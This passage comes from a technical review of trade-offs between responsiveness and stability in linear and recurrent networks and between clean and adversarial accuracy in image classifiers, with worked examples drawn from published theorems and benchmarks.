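If asymmetry has no limit, a designer can avoid the trade-off, at least when robustness is measured by the stability radius. Multiplying every weight in the k = 10 network by ten gives the matrix [[−10, 100], [0, −10]], which has a stability radius of 0.99 and a responsiveness of 1.28. Two unconnected nodes (k = 0) have almost the same radius but only a fifth of the responsiveness. Larger weights would widen the gap. Pasqualetti and colleagues therefore assume that asymmetry is bounded when they conclude that large networks with few drivers must be either fragile or unresponsive. The assumption holds if the total weight entering and leaving each node is limited.

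Whether very strong links solve the problem depends on the type of disturbance. A radius of 0.99 is only 1% of the strongest weight in that matrix, so the network is still fragile if errors are proportional to the weights, as rounding errors usually are.

### Numerical tests

Pasqualetti and colleagues tested the relation on synthetic networks of up to 100 nodes. With A fixed, responsiveness rose in proportion to the number of drivers. When the number of drivers was held at 20 and the network grew from 20 to 100 nodes, either responsiveness or the stability radius fell. The trade-off also appeared in a network under optimal linear feedback, where a higher penalty on control effort changed both quantities together.

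These tests mostly confirm the algebra. Three further tests used models from other fields:

- In an ecological model with 40 species, an existing algorithm repeatedly changed the interactions between species to increase their total abundance. The networks became more responsive and more fragile as it progressed.
- In a model of 100 neurons, an algorithm started from an unstable network and made it more robust. Responsiveness fell as it did so.
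- In a model of 100 vehicles following a leader, higher speed made the line of traffic both more responsive and more fragile.

The ecological test is the most informative about capability because the algorithm optimised for a different goal and fragility was a side effect. The networks were still simplified models, and none had learned a task from data. Pasqualetti and colleagues had earlier generated 1,000 random predator-prey networks of 20 species each and given each network the five drivers that maximised its average response. The more responsive networks again had smaller stability radii.

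### Average and worst-case control

Responsiveness averages over all directions in which inputs could move the state. An operator who wants to bring the state to a particular point may care instead about the direction in which it is hardest to move. Moving the state in that direction takes energy equal to one divided by the smallest singular value of the Gramian.

A network can have good average controllability and still need enormous energy to reach some states. In *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013) describe a discrete-time chain in which only the first node receives an input and each node passes half its value to the next. The chain is controllable at any length, but the smallest singular value of its Gramian is 2^(−2n+2) for n nodes. With ten nodes, the average singular value is 0.13, yet moving the last node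 to 1 takes 262,144 units of energy. For stable symmetric networks with a fixed number of drivers, they prove that the worst-case energy grows at least exponentially with the number of nodes. They also warn that choosing drivers to maximise the Gramian's trace, and therefore its average singular value, often gives poor worst-case control.

The stability radius also limits the response in the hardest direction, since the smallest singular value cannot exceed the average. But a network can lose much of its radius while that response barely improves. In the two-node example, raising k from 2 to 10 multiplies responsiveness by 17 and cuts the radius by three quarters, but raises the smallest singular value only from 0.19 to 0.25. Almost all the extra response is in a direction in which the network was already easy to steer. A network that responds strongly on average is therefore more exposed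 to noise, but not necessarily much easier to steer to a chosen state.

In *Trade-off Between Controllability and Robustness in Diffusively Coupled Networks*, Abbas, Shabbir and colleagues (2019) find a related conflict under quite different definitions. They study groups of agents that each move towards the states of their neighbours, as robots do when they agree on a common heading. Some agents, the leaders, also receive commands. If all agents shift together, nothing pulls them back, so the stability radius is zero and is no use here. Instead, they measure robustness by how little the agents scatter under random noise, which also reflects how well the network withstands lost links. They measure controllability by the number of leaders needed to bring the group to any state, whatever the non-zero strengths of the links.

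For a given number of agents N and diameter D (the longest of the shortest paths between two agents), the most robust network is a chain of groups in which every agent is linked to all the others in its own group and in the neighbouring groups. Two agents in the same group therefore have the same neighbours. If neither is a leader and all links are equally strong, both receive identical influences, and no command can move them apart. At most one agent per group can therefore not be a leader, so at least N − D − 1 leaders are necessary, and Abbas and colleagues prove that N − D are enough. With 21 agents and a diameter of 5, this means 15 or 16 leaders. Abbas and colleagues also construct a network of the same size and diameter that needs only 4.

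In the simulations, networks that needed the fewest leaders were much less robust than the densely connected chains. The leader counts are proven, but only for the two extremes, so they don't establish how robustness changes with the number of leaders in between. They also give only the number of inputs needed, not their size, so a network with 4 leaders may still need very large control signals.

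### When controllability makes robustness cheaper

The inequality of Pasqualetti and colleagues and the finding of Lee and colleagues, from the previous section, that good controllability makes robust control easier seem to conflict because they rest on different measures and assumptions. Lee and colleagues measure control in the hardest direction instead of on average, and their disturbances and commands enter through separate channels. They also measure the robustness of the system with its controller running, while the stability radius in the inequality describes the network alone.

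The two-node network with k = 10 shows how a controller can trade responsiveness for robustness margin. If the controller measures node 1 and sets the input to u = −10·x₁ + v, where v is any further command, the matrix becomes [[−1, 10], [−10, −1]], which is normal. The stability radius rises from 0.099 to 1, and responsiveness to v falls from 12.75 to 0.25, the maximum for a normal network with that radius. The inequality holds both with and without the feedback.

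To do this, the controller needs a sensor and must react quickly. Its feedback loop has a phase margin of only 11 degrees and becomes unstable if the controller acts more than 0.02 time units late. The stability radius alone does not show this weakness.

### Controllability of nonlinear recurrent networks

Unlike a linear network's responsiveness, a nonlinear network's depends on its current state, because each unit's activation function is steep in some places and flat in others. A tanh unit, for example, responds strongly when its total input is near zero and hardly at all when that input is far from zero. Pasqualetti and colleagues therefore claim their result for nonlinear networks only near a resting state, where a linear approximation holds.

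Whether inputs can reach every state is a question with a more general answer. Sontag and Sussmann (1997), in *Complete Controllability of Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, consider networks of the form

dx/dt = tanh(A·x + B·u)

They prove that inputs can bring the network from any state to any other, whatever the internal weights A, if no row of the input matrix B is zero and no two rows are equal or opposite. Each row contains the input weights of one unit. Almost every matrix meets this condition, and a single input can be enough.

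No such theorem holds for linear networks. Take two units with no internal links, which receive the same input with weights 1 and 2. In a linear network, the second unit always moves twice as far as the first, so no input can move the second alone. With tanh, the ratio of their speeds depends on the strength of the input. A very strong input moves both units at a speed close to 1, while a weak one moves the second nearly twice as fast as the first. An operator can therefore push both units up by 1 with a strong input lasting one time unit, then apply an input of −0.1 for about ten time units. The first unit returns to its starting point, and the second ends 0.98 below where it started.

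The condition does not involve A, so it holds equally for fragile and robust networks. Controllability in this yes-or-no sense therefore cannot trade off against any margin that depends only on the internal weights. However, the theorem does not limit the size, duration or precision of the inputs needed, and a trade-off would appear in those requirements. In the example, moving one unit by about 1 took eleven times as long as moving both together.

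Other results change the permitted inputs or the model. *Further results on controllability of recurrent neural networks* (Sontag and Qiao, 1999) extends the theorem to a slightly different way of feeding in the inputs. *On the control of recurrent neural networks using constant inputs* (Tamekue, Chen and Ching, 2024) restricts the inputs to constant or piecewise constant ones because the intended application is brain stimulation. *Forward Accessibility for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Albertini and Dai Pra) gives an algebraic test for a weaker property, forward accessibility, in both continuous time and discrete time, which most trained networks use. A network is forward accessible if the states that inputs can reach fill a solid region, which need not include every state.

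### Memory, stability and vanishing gradients

Many tasks require a recurrent network to remember an input for a long time. In a linear network, a long memory means a small stability radius. For example, if a single unit keeps a fraction a of its state at each step, a must be about 0.993 for the unit to retain half of an input after 100 steps. Increasing a by 0.007 would then make the unit lose its stability.

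A nonlinear unit can store information far more safely. Consider

hₜ = tanh(w·hₜ₋₁ + uₜ)

When w is greater than 1, the unit has two stable resting values, one positive and one negative, and can hold one bit indefinitely. A larger w lets the bit survive stronger disturbances. But the unit then becomes very hard to train, as Bengio, Simard and Frasconi explained in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (1994).

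Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the final error. For a weight that acted many steps ago, this depends on how much the state at that step affects the current state. By the chain rule, this effect is a product of one derivative per step (a matrix, if there are several units). *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, a 1995 follow-up, identifies this product as the source of the difficulty. Information is safe from noise when each step shrinks small deviations, which means each factor is below 1 in size. A product of many such factors shrinks exponentially, so the property that protects the stored bit also removes the signal from which the network could learn what to store.

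| Feedback weight w | Resting values | Steady opposing input at which the bit is lost | Effect of a small change in the state, ten steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | ±0.50 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 0.21 | 0.00009 |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 0.53 | 0.00000002 |

Raising w from 1.1 to 2 makes the stored bit 26 times more resistant to a steady push, but shrinks the gradient over ten steps by a factor of almost ten million.

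The exponential decay is a theorem about states in the region where deviations shrink. Experiments support the inference that networks therefore have trouble learning long dependencies. The conflict is between robust storage and learning by gradient descent. A network with w = 2 stores information well, and setting its weights by hand would avoid the learning problem. Bengio and colleagues therefore looked for alternatives to standard gradient descent, some of which had partial success in their tests on simple tasks.

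A recurrent network can preserve the gradient by carrying its state forward almost unchanged, as the memory cell of a long short-term memory network can do. The derivative per step is then close to 1, so errors in the state persist instead of being corrected. If each step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the accumulated noise after 100 steps has a standard deviation of 1, which equals the magnitude of a bit stored as plus or minus 1.

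### Networks with guaranteed stability

If stability and memory conflict, forcing a network to be stable should hurt its performance on tasks that need long memory. Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, studied networks in which every step shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor. They proved that a feedforward network, which sees only a limited window of recent inputs, can approximate such a network well. With a factor of 0.9, for instance, an input's influence falls below 1% of its original size after 44 steps, so older inputs hardly matter.

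They also found that stable networks often performed as well as unconstrained ones on standard sequence tasks. This suggests that long memory helped very little on those tasks, or that the unconstrained networks had not learned to use it. The finding applies to the particular tasks and networks tested, and a task that depends on distant inputs could give a different result.

Networks in which any two states converge are called contracting. Gill and Li (2026), in *Firing Rate Neural Network Implementations of Model Predictive Control*, prove how such a network reacts to altered weights. Their networks compute commands for a controlled machine and have units that output either zero or a positive number. Let μ be a number below 1 such that differences between states die out at rate 1 − μ or faster. If someone changes the input and the weights, then in the long run the network's internal state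 changes by at most

(direct effect of the new input + direct effect of the new weights) / (1 − μ)

With μ = 0.5 the network at most doubles these effects, but with μ = 0.99 it may multiply them by as much as 100. The same factor limits the response to inputs and to weight errors, so a strongly contracting network cannot amplify either much. This bound is the closest nonlinear counterpart here to the inequality for linear networks. It is only an upper bound, so a network with μ near 1 need not be responsive or fragile in practice. It also requires the altered network to still be contracting, which is guaranteed for symmetric weights if their largest eigenvalue stays below 1.

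A bounded error can still be large enough to matter. In one simulation, Gill and Li used such a network to balance a pendulum on a cart. They removed all links weaker than 0.01 and adjusted the rest slightly to keep the network contracting. The cart and pendulum moved much as before, but exceeded the position and angle limits the controller was supposed to enforce.

State-space models, a more recent family of sequence models, build stability into the way they store their weights. In Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023), the internal state follows a linear rule at each step, and each component keeps a fraction of its previous value. The formula for that fraction always gives a value between 0 and 1, so no setting of the stored parameters can make this part of the network unstable. The fraction also depends on the current input, which lets the model keep some information and drop the rest.

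With this design, a weight error can change how quickly a component forgets but can't make it unstable. Suppose that a component keeps the fraction exp(−exp(θ)) of its state at each step and has a θ of about −4.97, so that it forgets half of an input after 100 steps. If θ rises by 0.1, the half-life falls to about 90 steps, and the component remains stable. If the fraction were stored directly as a weight, an increase of 0.007 would make the component unstable. The algebra guarantees only stability, so a model that forgets too early can still give wrong answers.

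In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) tested how well trained recurrent networks tolerate weight errors. They built networks from chains of identical modules, each with 20 to 80 units, and trained them on two memory tasks. In the harder task, the network had to report whether the number of ones among the last n binary digits was odd or even, for every n up to 40. They then added random noise to the connections between modules. Networks with larger modules kept more of their accuracy, which Hamidi and colleagues attribute to redundancy.

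The noise scaling may explain part of this. The total size of the disturbance was the same for every network, so larger modules spread it over more connections. With 80 units per module, the typical change to a single weight was a quarter of what it was with 20.

They also compared training the connections between modules directly with training a small second network to generate them. Within each method, networks that solved harder tasks per trained parameter tended to be less robust. The second method gave a better combination of efficiency and robustness on both tasks, and its advantage in robustness was clearest in modules with fewer than 60 units. The correlation between efficiency and lower robustness comes from two artificial tasks, and it fits the claim that a robustness margin requires extra parameters. It does not test the inequality between responsiveness and stability radius, because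 the noise changed only the connections between modules, not the recurrent connections within them.

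## Accuracy and robustness to altered inputs

An image classifier has no state, so stability does not apply to it, and the relevant margin is its robustness to altered inputs. For ordinary networks this margin is tiny. In *On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional network called GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 90.78% of the test images correctly. After an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, too little for people to notice, it labelled 3.67% correctly.

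### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model err. Defining "slightly" requires a measure of distance. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each feature, such as a pixel, may change by at most ε. Under an ℓ2 limit, the vector of all changes may have a length of at most ε.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. If a model computes a score w·x from d features, an attacker who shifts every feature by ε in the worst direction changes the score by ε·(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the change can be large even when ε is small. The attack in the GoogLeNet example, the fast gradient sign method, applies this idea to a network. It computes how the loss depends on each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes several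 smaller steps and, after each one, moves the image back into the permitted range if it has left it.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model labels correctly under every alteration within the attacker's limit. Standard or clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly when the inputs are unaltered. Experimenters can't try every alteration, so they usually report accuracy under a particular attack, which can overstate the true robust accuracy, sometimes by a lot, but can't understate it. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, notes that many defences that need little computation appeared to work until someone tried a stronger attack.

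Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss L. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the limit:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and E the average over the data. In practice, the training program uses the current weights to attack each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. If the attack takes ten steps, each adjustment requires eleven gradient computations instead of one.

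In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training, which uses difficult variants of the training images, produced networks with lower clean accuracy than ordinary training did when both used the full training sets. The gap grew with ε. When there were few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

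### A problem in which accuracy rules out robustness

To explain this, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature is a Gaussian random number with mean η·y and variance 1, where η = 3/√d.

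With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, and a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√d = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. The sign of this average predicts the label correctly about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change each feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean of every weak feature to −η·y, which points towards the wrong label. The same classifier is then right only about 0.1% of the time. The change is far too small to flip the strong feature, whose two values are 2 apart.

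Tsipras and colleagues prove that this problem affects every classifier, however complex. If standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ (δ is now an error rate), then against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η

robust accuracy ≤ δ·p/(1 − p)

The trade-off arises on inputs where the strong feature and the weak ones point to different labels. Take p = 0.95 and a classifier with 99% standard accuracy, so that δ = 0.01. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the classifier can follow it on at most a fifth of those without exceeding a 1% error rate. An attack creates the same kind of disagreement on the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these inputs from unaltered ones where the features disagree, so it again follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.2 × 95% = 19%.

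| Standard accuracy (p = 0.95) | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the 95% in the top row. Gaining the last few points of standard accuracy therefore requires a very large loss of robustness. More data does not help, because the limit is a property of the problem itself. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that when the weak features have a slightly larger mean (at least 4/√d), a common linear classifier trained in the ordinary way has over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, the same classifier has standard and robust accuracy of p.

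The limit depends on the size of the attack. Against shifts of η/2 instead of 2η, the averaging classifier still gets 93% of inputs right. The theorem also doesn't establish whether photographs resemble this problem. Tsipras and colleagues offer some evidence from linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to weakly predictive pixels, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a threshold of predictiveness. As they trained ordinary classifiers on more of the weak pixels, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell.

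People seem to recognise objects accurately and robustly, which suggests that photographs contain enough robust information. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore.

### An exact trade-off in linear regression

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) calculates the whole trade-off frontier for linear regression. The quantity to predict is a weighted sum of many features plus noise, with true weights θ₀. The features are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The model predicts with its own weights θ, and an attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. The best attack moves the input along θ, in whichever direction increases the error, and changes the prediction by ε·‖θ‖. If the error without the attack is e,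 the squared error under attack is therefore (|e| + ε·‖θ‖)².

With unlimited data, every model on the frontier has weights θ = s·θ₀, where s is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that noise and signal are equally strong and ε = 0.5. This is a small attack, since an input with 1,000 features typically has a length of about 32. The average squared errors, called risks, divided by the number of features, are then

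standard risk = 1 + (1 − s)²
adversarial risk = standard risk + s²/4 + 0.80·s·√(standard risk)

| s | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true weights) | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0.4 | 1.36 | 1.77 |

Shrinking the weights reduces the effect of an attack, but it also makes the model respond too weakly to real differences between inputs. The first fifth of the shrinkage raises standard risk by 4% and cuts adversarial risk by 10%. Shrinking further to s = 0.52 adds much more standard risk for a smaller further cut in adversarial risk, and beyond that point both risks rise.

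This conflict depends on noise in the data. Without noise, the formulas of Javanmard and colleagues give no trade-off for any ε below about 0.8, because the true weights then minimise both risks.

Weights estimated from few examples partly fit the noise and tend to be too large, and the term ε·‖θ‖ in the adversarial loss counteracts this. When there are fewer examples than features, adversarial training with a small or moderate ε therefore lowers the standard risk as well. With ten examples per feature, this benefit is almost gone, and increasing ε soon raises the standard risk. With unlimited data, adversarial training reaches the frontier exactly. In this model, scarce data hides the trade-off, which may also explain why Tsipras and colleagues saw clean accuracy fall only with larger training sets.

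The result is exact but does not transfer directly to image recognition. In regression, the correct answer changes slightly whenever the input does, so a model that ignores small input changes always misses some real changes in the answer. A photograph of a dog, however, still shows a dog after a small change to its pixels.

### Are real images too far apart for a trade-off?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that a trade-off between the two is avoidable if images of different classes are far enough apart. A dataset is r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that, for any such dataset, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change of size up to r.

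The classifier chooses the class closest to the input, measuring distance to the nearest possible member of each class. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. A change of size r can raise the first distance to at most r and lower the others to no less than r, so the correct class remains the closest, except for a possible tie at exactly r. These distances, divided by r, have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, so a smooth function can be perfectly accurate on separated data.

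Yang and colleagues then measured the separation in four image datasets, using the largest difference in any one pixel value as the distance:

| Dataset | Usual attack size ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Largest r, as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
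| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

They first removed a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels from the last two datasets. Distances between test images and training images of other classes were slightly larger still. They conclude from this that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

The measurements do not justify that conclusion, because a sample from the problem of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Suppose the sample has 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each. Any two examples differ randomly in all of these features, and it is almost certain that every pair with opposite labels differs by more than 4 in at least one of them. That is over 60 times the attack size of 0.06, while the corresponding ratio for CIFAR-10 is 7. Distances in a sample can be this large simply because there are many features,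 and a classifier with 99% accuracy on new examples from this problem still cannot exceed 19% robust accuracy.

The argument fails when it moves from the sample to the classes. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible member of a class, and nobody has a list of, for example, all possible pictures of dogs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns complete distributions, while they measured only samples. They argue that near-identical images of different classes are at least too rare to appear in test sets. This shows that a classifier could be accurate and robust on a given test set, but not that any training method could find it without seeing that set.

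In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network reached a robust accuracy of about 93% on its CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.5% on test images. The network was flexible enough to be robust on the images it had seen, but much of this robustness did not carry over to new ones. They also tested TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% and clean accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. The network without dropout was evidently not on the trade-off frontier, since a change in training improved both properties.

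Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the trade-off is inevitable for all neural networks. They adapt the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, treating a network's loss as a wave function, and derive a lower limit on the product of the input's spread and the spread of the loss's slope. But this inequality applies to the loss of any classifier, including a perfectly accurate and robust one, so it cannot rule such a classifier out. Their measurements are mixed. Over 50 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, GoogLeNet's clean accuracy rose from 67.7% to 86.6%, while its robust accuracy fell from 10.6% to 0.08%. On MNIST, a residual network's clean accuracy rose from 98.7% to 99.6% and its robust accuracy rose from 90.9% to 98.3%.

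### Classifiers that are too simple, and too little data

If a robust and accurate classifier exists, training might miss it because the network cannot represent it. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, attribute this explanation to Preetum Nakkiran. For one particular problem, he proved that every linear classifier satisfies

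robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive γ. If γ were 0.5, for example, a standard error of 1% would force a robust error of at least 90%. Nakkiran's explanation is that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and that a more complex classifier could avoid the loss.

An invented problem shows how this can happen. Each of 90,000 features is a random whole number between −10 and 10, plus 0.1 if the label is positive or minus 0.1 if it is negative. A linear classifier that averages the features is almost always right, because the whole numbers nearly cancel out. If an attacker shifts each feature by 0.09 towards the wrong label, the linear classifier's accuracy falls to about 69%. A classifier that subtracts the nearest whole number from each feature and uses only the remainder is right every time, with or without the attack. Rounding is not a linear operation, so no linear classifier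 can do this.

Yang and colleagues got results that fit this account when they trained a smaller and a larger network on MNIST with the same strong setting of TRADES. The smaller network's clean accuracy was 97.5%, compared with 99.2% after ordinary training. The larger network lost no clean accuracy, reaching 99.6% clean and 98.7% robust accuracy. The next section covers the law of robustness, which relates the number of parameters to how smooth a network can be.

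However, complexity cannot be the whole explanation. Morris and colleagues describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, but the theorem covers all classifiers, so it also applies to larger networks. Simplicity is a possible cause of the loss, but the argument for it does not establish how much of the loss on real images it explains.

A lack of data is another possible cause. Javanmard and colleagues cite work by Aditi Raghunathan and others, who studied a problem in which one classifier is both accurate and robust, but training on a small sample fails to find it. Extra unlabelled data reduced the trade-off in some cases. One way to use this data is to predict its labels with a model trained on labelled images, then train on both sets.

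Two theoretical results suggest how much extra data robustness may require. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) study two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, where one labelled example can be enough for good standard accuracy. They prove that a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d can close the gap between their lower bounds on standard and robust error. Kumano finds a similar ratio for models that learn from examples in their input. When the attack nearly cancels the difference between the classes, these models need one example for standard prediction, and a number proportional to √d for robust prediction, to come within a fixed distance of the best possible error.

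The amount of data needed for real images is unknown. Yang and colleagues tested Raghunathan's training method and found that a large gap remained, but they didn't include the unlabelled images that were supposed to help. The trade-offs in linear regression and in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues persist even with unlimited data.

### How far adversarial training moves the boundary

Two theorems from 2026 describe what adversarial training does when data is unlimited and the model is flexible enough. Both allow the classes to overlap, so even the best classifier, called the Bayes classifier, makes some errors. It assigns each input to the class that is more likely for that input.

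Morris and colleagues bound the distance between its decision boundary and that of the best adversarially trained classifier. They consider two classes and place no restriction on the classifier's complexity. They prove that the distance is at most

C·√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and C·ε if it is smooth

The constant C does not depend on ε. The theorem requires the balance between the classes to shift at a definite rate across the boundary. An earlier bound by two of the same three researchers was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)) for inputs with d features. When ε = 0.01 and d = 100, ε^(1/(d+2)) is 0.96, while √ε is 0.1.

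A one-dimensional example shows why the boundary moves. Suppose that, from left to right across the Bayes boundary, the density of class 1 rises with slope 2 and the density of class 0 falls with slope 1. An attacker can push members of class 0 right by ε and members of class 1 left by ε. The best boundary under this attack is where the density of class 0 at a distance ε to the left equals the density of class 1 at a distance ε to the right, which is ε/3 to the left of the Bayes boundary.

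The move adds only ε²/6 to the clean error. Near the Bayes boundary the two classes are almost equally common, so choosing the less common one there adds little error. More generally, moving the boundary a small distance reduces accuracy in proportion to the square of that distance. For small attacks and smooth boundaries, robustness therefore reduces accuracy very little.

This is harder to apply to photographs. In the smooth case, the constant C grows in proportion to the number of features, which is in the thousands even for small images, so the bound may allow a very large shift. Morris and colleagues also guarantee similar bounds for finite samples, but the number of examples must exceed a multiple of ε^(−kd), with k between 1.5 and 3. For d = 10 features and ε = 0.1, ε^(−kd) is at least 10¹⁵.

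Kumano's theorem identifies when adversarial training costs accuracy permanently. It concerns linear transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models. They learn a new task from labelled examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Each task has two Gaussian classes with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same matrix of variances and covariances Σ. The best weights for unaltered inputs and for inputs under an ℓ2 attack are

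Σ⁻¹μ and (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

Here I is the identity matrix, and the number τ is zero without an attack and grows with the attack's size. If every direction that helps to tell the classes apart is equally noisy, both formulas give weights in the same proportions, and robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy. If at least two such directions differ in noise, the proportions differ, and Kumano proves that an adversarially trained model's clean error then stays above the minimum by a fixed amount, even with infinitely many training tasks and examples. An ordinarily trained model never reaches the minimum robust error.

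Two features are enough to see the effect. The class means are ±2 for the first feature, with a standard deviation of 1, and ±0.3 for the second, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second feature is the more precise of the two, but an attacker can reverse it with a much smaller change. For an attack of size 0.5, the formulas give:

| Weights | Ratio of second weight to first | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
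|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack | 15 | 99.98% | 29% |
| Best under attack | 0.71 | 98.6% | 94.5% |

The robust weights rely far less on the second feature, just as a robust classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' problem has to ignore the weak features. A more complex classifier would not help, since Kumano proved that no classifier has a lower robust error than these linear ones.

This permanent loss is compatible with the small loss that follows from the bounds of Morris and colleagues. If the attack in the example is ten times smaller, the best robust weights reduce clean accuracy by less than 0.001 percentage points. The loss depends on the size of the attack compared with the features that a classifier relies on for its accuracy. Nobody can make that comparison for photographs from theory alone, because their distribution is unknown.

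### Clean and robust accuracy on image benchmarks

The measured loss of accuracy from training for robustness varies widely between datasets. In experiments by Yang and colleagues (2020), training with TRADES did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images for MNIST, but reduced it by about nine percentage points for CIFAR-10. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, their table gives results for TRADES combined with dropout.

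| Dataset | Ordinary training: clean / robust accuracy | TRADES: clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (larger network) | 99.5% / 86.0% | 99.6% / 98.7% |
| SVHN | 95.9% / 2.7% | 94.1% / 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% / 0% | 84.7% / 52.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 93.5% / 7.9% | 90.8% / 82.3% |

The attack was projected gradient descent with ten steps, so stronger attacks might give lower robust accuracies. The attack size also differs between rows, from 0.1 on MNIST to 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet, so part of the variation may come from the attack rather than the images.

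Researchers still treat the loss of clean accuracy as an open problem. Wang and colleagues found that some of this loss does not improve robustness. In CIFAR-10 experiments, they identified training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack a tenth of the usual size could make it misclassify. Weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly changed the network's final robustness and, at a suitable strength, improved its clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the remaining images made the network much less robust. At least part of the measured trade-off therefore comes from the usual training method, which attacks all images equally hard.

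Kumano's 2026 experiments show that adversarial training can still substantially lower clean accuracy in newer architectures. He trained six-layer transformers on two-class image classification tasks, then tested them on classes they had not seen. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. This 3.4-point drop is smaller than the typical variation between training runs, so the transformers may have gained robustness on Caltech-256 with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

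## How many parameters a smooth network needs

When Yang and colleagues trained two networks for robustness on MNIST, the smaller one lost clean accuracy and the larger one did not. A theorem called the law of robustness may explain the difference. It implies that a smooth function can need far more parameters than a steep one to fit the same noisy data.

### Interpolation, noise and smoothness

A network interpolates its training data if it reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. Matching n labels means solving n equations, which normally takes about n adjustable parameters, though many networks have far more.

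Suppose labels are +1 or −1 and 10% of them are flipped at random. The best prediction for an input whose true label is +1 is then 0.8, and its average squared error is 0.36, which is the noise level σ². A model with a training error well below 0.36 has memorised some of the flipped labels, and an interpolating model has memorised all of them.

Smoothness matters because it guarantees a margin. Suppose a classifier answers according to the sign of a score g with Lipschitz constant L. Moving the input by a distance r changes the score by at most L·r, so the answer cannot change until r reaches |g|/L. With several classes, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up replaces |g|. A gap of 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 4 guarantee a margin of 0.25. Multiplying all scores by ten would multiply both the gap and the Lipschitz constant by ten and leave the margin unchanged, so a small Lipschitz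 constant helps only if the gap is also wide.

A small Lipschitz constant limits how much a small change in the input can change the output, but a large constant does not prove that the network is fragile, because the function may be steep only far from any realistic input.

### The law and its size for MNIST

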